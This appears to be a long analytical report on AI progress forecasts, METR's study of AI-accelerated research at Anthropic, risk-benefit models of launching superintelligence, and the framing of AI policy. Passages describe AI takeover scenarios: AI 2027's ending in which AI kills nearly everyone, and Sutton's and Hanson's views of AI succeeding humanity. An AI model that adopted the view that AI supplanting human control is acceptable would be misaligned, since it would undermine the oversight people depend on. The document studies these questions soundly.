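The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI capability. It gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is close to the trend since 2024. Progress was slower before then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed these models, so the acceleration is not by itself evidence that AI is improving itself.

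A point on the index has no obvious meaning in daily life, and a model can do well on tests and badly at messier work. METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. But this measure is no longer reliable for the best models. When the longest time horizon was 12 hours, Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was already close to the most METR could measure, because long tasks are expensive to build and check. METR has since called values above 16 hours unreliable.

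The second speed is harder to observe because most of the evidence is inside the companies. The best estimate is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but it covers only one company, and much of the evidence behind it is not public.

The simplest measure of diffusion is the share of firms that use AI. In the United States it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. This measure counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised its whole business. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. In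 July, Noahpinion pointed out that AI had just disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, while long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any person, and it uses that AI to help build one that surpasses the best human AI researchers by September. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, but their median forecasts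 were somewhat later.

The scenario "AI 2027" predicted a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Its authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. This estimate assumes a constant pace, whereas the scenario depends on AI speeding up.

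A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important number was much further behind. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's contribution to speeding up AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that nobody can observe this contribution directly, and that the figure was so low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. If so, the 17% is mainly evidence that their starting estimate was too high, and weaker evidence of how fast AI's contribution has grown.

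In December 2025 a new version of the authors' model put the full automation of programming about three years later than the original had, mostly because they expected AI to help less with research before that point. In April 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz then concluded from METR's report, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that research was accelerating several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough, because METR measured one company's progress on benchmarks, while the scenario's multiplier describes progress in algorithms. But it suggests that AI could be behind the scenario in capability but ahead of it in how much AI helps with research.

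### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

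Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. This may explain why Epoch AI's public index is still close to its old trend.

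METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure it reached largely by ruling out other causes. For example, Anthropic's training compute had not been growing faster than before. According to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, which is about 0.7, or nearly 40% of current progress.

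Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them much more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, something else must be holding research back, such as the computing power available for experiments. But they may be wrong, as programmers were in METR's trial in early 2025, when they thought AI had made them faster but it had made their tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and found that AI now made some of the same programmers about 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were consistent with no speedup. The true gains could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

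Time saved is also different from value created. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. It might have taken days to build by hand, but without AI the researcher might never have thought it worth building.

Another estimate of AI's effect on productivity uses the volume of code. In July a METR researcher considered a hypothetical case in which Anthropic's staff had spent half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code. A standard economic formula gives a productivity increase of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times. The formula assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, but METR (2026) warns that AI may simply write longer code.

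The exact figure matters because Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, by which point it plans to have stronger security and monitoring. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already reached the threshold.

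Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The motive is reasonable, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that “it's hard to say exactly how much” AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

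### Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them

Faster AI progress becomes an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better AI speeds up progress by doing more research, but each further improvement also takes more work because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose the first step takes 12 months. The table shows how long the next steps take if each needs more research than the last but also makes AI more productive at research.

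| Research needed per step grows by | AI's research output per step grows by | Months for the first four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 12, 9, 7, 5 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 12, 16, 21, 28 |

In the first row, all the later steps arrive within four years, however many there are. In the last row, AI does all the research but still improves ever more slowly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model with a single parameter for the balance between the two forces. With increasing returns, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, because it would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, but it might become very capable first.

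We can't tell from METR's finding which row we are in, because AI tools could double the pace of research once and then not increase it further.

Naam expects something closer to the last row. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a rough example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 2% through better research, which leads to another 0.4%, and so on. The total levels off at 12.5%. The loop would keep going only if each 10% led to another 10%, five times the 2% in this example.

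Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that returns to research diminish, that faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign of acceleration. He wrote in September, and METR's report is evidence against his last point, but the other three could still be true.

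According to Noahpinion's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but the outcome also depends on how productive automated researchers would be. The past trend is weak evidence about that, because people did nearly all the research until recently.

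The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to greatly speed up AI research. He argues that the field resembles mathematics because researchers in both can check answers and let AI practise thousands of times. In mathematics, AI went from failing at addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He says AI already works about ten times as fast as people, and that without nights or weekends off, an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. But it would still have to wait for training runs to finish. Judgement may be another obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that, according to METR, AI was not yet making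 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

### Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates make AGI seem closer than the full forecasts do, because they leave out the chance that it does not come this century. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

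By the institute's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. The crucial step in *AI 2027* only requires AI to be excellent at programming and AI research. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI as the institute defines it in 2040 without contradicting themselves. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would still disagree, because they expect automated researchers to close the remaining gaps very quickly.

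Forecasts about AI can depend as much on how a question is worded as on what it asks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so a real difference between the two milestones can hardly explain a 69-year gap. Forecasts this sensitive to wording are weak evidence for any particular decade. In a 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

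### What opposed forecasters agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree about much of the near future. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and they expect models to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, though AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment.

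Kokotajlo and his colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think AI will be a normal technology until someone develops what both sides call strong AGI. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future, but they disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, and they consider superintelligence plausible within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic growth to come gradually, as it did with earlier technologies. Since the two sides agree on what strong AGI would mean, evidence about whether it is close could also bring them closer on policy.

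### Policies that depend on the forecast

The joint statement supports several policies that make sense at either speed. Others are much more attractive under one forecast than the other.

| Policy | If AI research runs away within a few years | If progress stays gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and reporting on internal models | Governments can notice a secret explosion | Regulators learn how and where AI fails |
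| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems | A misaligned AI has less power | Ordinary errors do less damage |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Stops new models from following within days | Gains less safety and slightly delays new models |
| Open release of the most capable models | Nobody could recall a dangerous system | Defenders and smaller companies benefit |
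| A ten-year programme to retrain workers | Comes too late | Matches the pace of change |

The first two rows are a good place to start because people who hold either forecast can support them. For the rest, a government could prepare rules now and apply them only if research accelerates past a certain point. Fist and Khan make a similar recommendation, that the US government keep the option of pacing open. But somebody would have to notice the acceleration in time, and METR needed 11 weeks and a lot of help from Anthropic's staff to produce an uncertain estimate. If a new generation of models arrived every two months, such an estimate would be out of date before anyone published it. Regulators would therefore need continuous access to the data, and might have to act on weaker evidence than they would like.

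### What to watch until the end of 2028

A second measurement like METR's, at Anthropic and at other companies, would be most informative. If Anthropic's pace doubled again without a faster increase in computing power, that would be strong evidence that the loop is getting stronger. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate while the models kept improving, Naam's view would become more plausible.

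Epoch AI's index gives a public version of the same test. If it continues to rise by 14 or 15 points a year, the best score will be about 196 in September 2028. At twice that pace, it would be about 225, though the existing benchmarks may become too easy before then. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of acceleration. He also watches the price of computing power. If algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip would do more valuable work, so the price should rise.

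How much research AI does without people matters too. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of the year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If people still choose the goals after March 2028, judgement will look like a real bottleneck. If research is fully automated but its pace rises only modestly, that would be even better evidence for Naam, who claims that even fully autonomous research would not accelerate out of control. Garicano and Imas's claim would look weaker if the cost of each unit of progress fell as AI did more of the work.

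These observations would not settle how quickly the economy will change, which is better judged by the share of firms using AI, the share reporting an effect on profit, and the growth of productivity. If Anthropic's pace doubles again by 2028 while the share of US firms using AI rises by only a few percentage points a year, *AI 2027* would have been broadly right about the laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the offices and hospitals that use their products. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, even if frontier research had slowed.

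## What risk is worth what benefit, and who decides?

In the hypothetical vote on a two-year slowdown, Adams would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and Baker 10%. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to derive such limits from more basic values, like how much people gain from extra wealth or years of life. Even if the forecast stays the same, changing those values can move the best launch date by decades.

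### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that an economics journal published in 2024, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to choose how long to run it. In his simpler model, another year is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × v < annual growth

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The first year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and adds 10%. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more money. Once v reaches 10, they should stop.

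How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and describe it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
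|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Every row uses the same forecast, but a small change in the forecast can matter as much as a change in γ. If the annual risk is 2%, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the AI adds only 10%, so society should never switch it on at any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

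In a second model, AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start, and those who survive may become infinitely rich. When γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction is then worth taking, which Jones finds unappealing. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, a life of infinite wealth is only 7. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to about 7%.

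Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does, because an extra century of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra million dollars does. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. This is partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

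Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and later corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

### The best time for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. He assumes people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now with a risk x of killing everyone gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long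 as x is below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Someone with the same forecast who discounts the future by 3% a year would break even at about 44%.

Bostrom's first calculation compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk and that ten years of safety work would cut it to 5%. These inputs are assumptions. Launching now gives everyone 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years. Someone with a 95% chance of surviving the wait can expect 0.95 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,260 years, by waiting. Someone with a 50% chance can expect only 665. (The years lived during the wait are left out, and would add at most ten.)

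A ten-year delay is better for anyone whose chance of surviving it is above about 84%. A healthy 30-year-old should therefore want the delay, and a seriously ill 80-year-old should not. They agree on every fact, and each cares only about living longer. Stevenson would still count this as a disagreement in attitude, because they cannot both have what they want.

Bostrom also works out the best launch date when the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. With his figures, it is worth waiting only while another year removes roughly two percentage points of risk, because about 2.5% of people would die during that year. His formula gives these waits:

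| Risk if launched today | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

These waits are probably too short, even for someone who shares Bostrom's values. They assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the wait of 8 months becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because death rates will rise as the people now alive get older. Much of the apparent case for haste therefore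 comes from a simplification about mortality that better data could correct.

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years (“swift to harbor, slow to berth”). Amodei's waiting period also comes after a model exists, when people can examine it. Bostrom stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

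### Counting future generations

Bostrom's best-known paper on delay, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), counts everyone who might ever live. It argues that each second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are consistent because they answer different questions. On the 2003 view, a ten-year delay is trivial compared with the benefit of cutting the risk from 20% to 5%.

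Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason not to delay AI for ever, since something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting about 29 years then gives humanity the best chance of survival. With the same forecast for AI, Bostrom's formula for people now alive gave a wait of 8 months, or 11 years with the lower death rate. Binder (2021) analyses this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

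All these results depend on how much risk a delay removes, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario is 75%. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first and then follow its original development path some months late. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan does not convert risk into money, so readers have to judge whether the lower risk is worth the loss.

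### What the sums leave out

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he may disagree with Bostrom about the forecast as well as the values. Assuming a shared forecast helps to separate the disagreement about values from the one about facts.

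The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy children. Jones shares this concern in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, where he says AI developers may tolerate more risk than the average person and so be more willing to gamble. If everyone agreed that the risk was one in a billion, few people would insist on being asked, since we already impose tiny risks on each other by driving. At 5%, many would still say that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their permission, however large the benefit.

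Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two cases should not count equally, which could justify accepting less risk. No forecast would settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on what would happen in each case.

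Who would benefit from superintelligence is partly a matter of forecasts. Suppose it carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and only a tenth of people get the treatment that lets them live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to about 141, but for the nine in ten who don't get the treatment, it falls to 32. If everyone came to believe that the treatment would be cheap and available to all, the objection that most people lose out would largely disappear. Otherwise people would have to decide whether an enormous gain for a few can justify a loss for everyone else.

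Concern for the worst off can favour launching sooner. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. Similarly, in Jones's model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as an average American has a v of only 2.5 and would run the AI even at an annual risk of 2%. But someone who thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little would wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because much of what makes old age hard might no longer apply.

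People who dislike concentrated power would often support the same policy if they agreed on whether a fast launch or a pause posed the greater danger. Some fear that a fast launch would give one company or government lasting control. Bostrom warns that a pause could also concentrate power, for example by pushing AI into military programmes or creating a strong enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. Even if people agreed on the forecast, some would accept a more powerful state in return for a lower risk of extinction, and others would not.

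In Jones's model, a person who loses a job but can consume more is better off. Whether people will lose their jobs, and whether they will be poor if they do, are questions of fact. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh see no guarantee that people could live on the wages left to them. The Mechanize founders expect dividends and welfare to keep people out of poverty. If they are right, the worry about income would disappear, but a nurse who values being needed by her patients might still think she had lost something that dividends could not replace.

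### Would AI successors be a loss?

Some people do not regard the end of human control as a catastrophe. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth. Hanson thinks of such minds as humanity's descendants and suspects that people fear them partly out of prejudice against outsiders. He adds that human descendants would also come to have values very different from ours.

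In his interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gives four reasons for expecting a succession: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power and resources. All four are empirical claims, and someone could accept them and still dread the outcome. According to the summary in Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, he also treats the succession as potentially good, which is a value judgement.

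Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful AI could pursue almost any goal, and that most of those goals would lead to a future with almost nothing of value. So part of his dispute with Hanson is about what the successors would be like. If everyone agreed that they would feel nothing and care about nothing, few people would celebrate them. Even the factual question of whether they would feel anything is hard to settle. Cosmos Institute reports that Chalmers gives AI a 25% chance of being conscious within a decade, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth sees no plausible path to consciousness for language models.

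Suppose instead that the successors would be conscious, happy and kinder than people. Some critics might then drop their objection. Others would still mind if humanity died out, much as the prospect of better children would not console parents for the death of their own. It would also matter whether people had agreed to be replaced, which raises the question of consent again.

### When the disagreement remains

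When people still disagree after accepting the same forecast, they need a fair way to choose a policy. One possibility is to compensate those who bear the risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, which no AI company could pay. Companies would also have to pay in advance, and some people would refuse the money at any price. If payments were based on what people would pay for their own safety, poor people would receive less, so it would be cheaper to endanger them.

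Compensation is more practical for smaller losses, such as unemployment, and for people who would lose by waiting. In the example of the ten-year delay, the 80-year-old has a 50% chance of surviving. If better medicine raised that chance above 84%, waiting would be in their interest too. A government that slowed frontier AI could therefore spend more on medical research and on getting existing AI tools into hospitals, though this would probably not help everyone in time.

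Voting is another possibility, but the majority may choose the option with the smaller total gain. Suppose 60% of voters have a 95% chance of surviving the ten years and 40% have a 50% chance. If everyone votes for the option that gives them the longer expected life, the majority chooses to wait. Yet the average voter can expect about 1,024 years by waiting and 1,120 by launching now. Choosing between the vote, which gives each person equal weight, and the average, which gives each year equal weight, is itself a value judgement. Children and future generations cannot vote, and neither can foreigners, who would share the risk.

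To protect people's rights, a law could forbid anyone to impose more than a certain risk, whatever the benefits. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a limit, giving as an example a maximum of 1% existential risk per company per month. Gan points out that a 1% monthly risk adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year. Someone who shares Adams's values would want a much lower limit.

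A ceiling on risk can conflict with a government's other promises. In Gan's scenario, the government also promises that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival does not take the lead. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If the research is less productive than that, the government has to break the ceiling or risk losing the lead. It could decide in advance which promise comes first.

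## How claims about inevitability and speed shape opinion and policy

A government can set a ceiling on risk only if people believe there is a choice to make. Three common ways of arguing in the public debate affect whether they believe this. Calling advanced AI inevitable turns attention from whether to build it to how to adapt to it. Saying that AI is moving very fast can make a law seem urgent or premature, depending on the speaker. Attacking an opponent's motives lets people avoid both questions. There is good evidence that politicians, companies and campaigners argue in these ways, but much less evidence of how far these arguments change what people want.

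### From whether to build to how to adapt

Governments have used the language of inevitability for years. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) analysed official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, mostly from 2017 to 2020, and found much the same story in all four. The strategies describe AI as a historic force that is about to transform society, and say the country has to keep up with its rivals. A German paper warns that “the fast beat the slow”. National leaders then offer to guide their people through the change. Bareis and Katzenbach call this somewhat inconsistent, because if nobody can resist the force, it is hard to see what leaders have left to decide.

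Much of the inconsistency disappears if the arrival of AI is considered separately from the form it takes. In these documents, the four governments took AI's arrival for granted, and so treated the question of whether to build it as settled, but they had very different plans for its form. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethics, France medicine and the environment, the United States free enterprise, and China social order and monitoring.

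Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that the strategies help create the future they describe, because governments back them with money and rules. This is plausible, but a close reading of documents cannot show that the language caused the spending. A government that wanted to invest in AI for economic reasons would probably have written a similar strategy to justify it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk also constrain what governments do.

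Ordinary people seem to support regulation even when they expect advanced AI to arrive. In a US survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), very few people thought AI would never reach the level of a human expert, and a majority expected superhuman AI. Nearly three quarters still supported slow, heavily regulated development, so most of these supporters must have wanted to slow something they expected, or at least did not rule out. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, which is a reason to be careful with its choice of questions. Support might also have been even higher if fewer people had thought advanced AI was coming anyway.

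### What experiments on framing have tested

No good experiment seems to have tested whether calling AI inevitable changes support for regulation. The closest evidence comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments it ran with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message about AI, and a control group read nothing.

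FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that a message explaining that people choose the training data, design and test the programs, and interpret the results made participants less likely to believe that AI can function without humans. But someone can accept that AI needs people and still think nobody can stop companies from building it.

FrameWorks also found that telling people AI has no human-like awareness reassured those who had feared it might take over. FrameWorks welcomes this effect because it regards such fears as a misconception, but people who think loss of control is a real danger would welcome it much less. A message that makes people feel they can influence AI may also make them less worried about losing control of it, so the message's effect on support for a slowdown is hard to predict.

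Short messages can change opinions on regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). The experiment did not directly test claims about inevitability.

A better test would give everyone the same description of AI's benefits and risks. One group would also read that AI will advance whatever governments do, and another that governments can delay it. Researchers would then ask two questions: would a law slow AI down, and would you support a two-year slowdown if it worked? If the inevitability message changed only answers to the first question, it would have changed beliefs about feasibility. If it also changed answers to the second, people might have adjusted their wishes to what they thought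 they could get. Researchers cannot separate these effects with a poll that asks only whether people support a law.

### Speed as a reason for law and against it

After the US midterm elections in November 2026, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, argued for comprehensive federal oversight of AI rather than regulation one issue at a time, because “time is gonna move very quickly here” (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). California governor Gavin Newsom had drawn a different conclusion in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models, partly because he thought rules for such a young technology have to be adaptable. But he also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

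Faster progress can be a reason to delay a law, because the law would go out of date sooner, and also a reason to pass it now, because delay becomes more dangerous. Suppose a law passed now has a 60% chance of being badly designed, which would do 2 units of harm, while waiting a year carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would do 10. The expected harm is 1.2 units from acting now and 1 from waiting, so it is better to wait. If faster progress raises the two chances to 80% and 20%, the expected harm is 1.6 from acting and 2 from waiting, so it is better to act. With other numbers, faster progress could favour waiting. The answer also depends on a value judgment about how bad the disaster would be compared with a bad law.

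The argument that AI is moving too fast to regulate is also stronger against some types of law than others. It may be a good objection to a rule that names a particular number of computing operations, but a poor one to a duty to report serious incidents.

Reports on polls can merge separate opinions about AI's speed and its regulation. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. The Fox News figures it cites are for two separate opinions. They show that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly and 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate it. A voter who thinks AI is moving too quickly and doubts that the government can regulate it may want the government to act faster, or may have given up on it.

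### Attacks on motive

Penniman also said AI leaders want only rules that do not really restrict them, and that they support politicians of both parties to get their way. In Nazzaro and Frazin's report *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said data centres had come to represent “corruption” from “Big Tech oligarchs”. Critics make the same kind of charge against supporters of a slowdown when they say Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

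Campaigns used this argument heavily in 2026. Annie Andrews, who defeated Senator Darlene Graham in South Carolina, ran advertisements portraying Graham as President Trump's puppet and as caring more about a data centre than the cost of living. Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The money gives voters a reason to distrust Graham's judgement on AI, but it is not evidence of whether the data centre would raise their electricity bills.

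It is also unclear how many votes such attacks change. Andrews won in a year when Democrats did well across the country, and her advertisements covered several subjects.

### Four speakers and several questions

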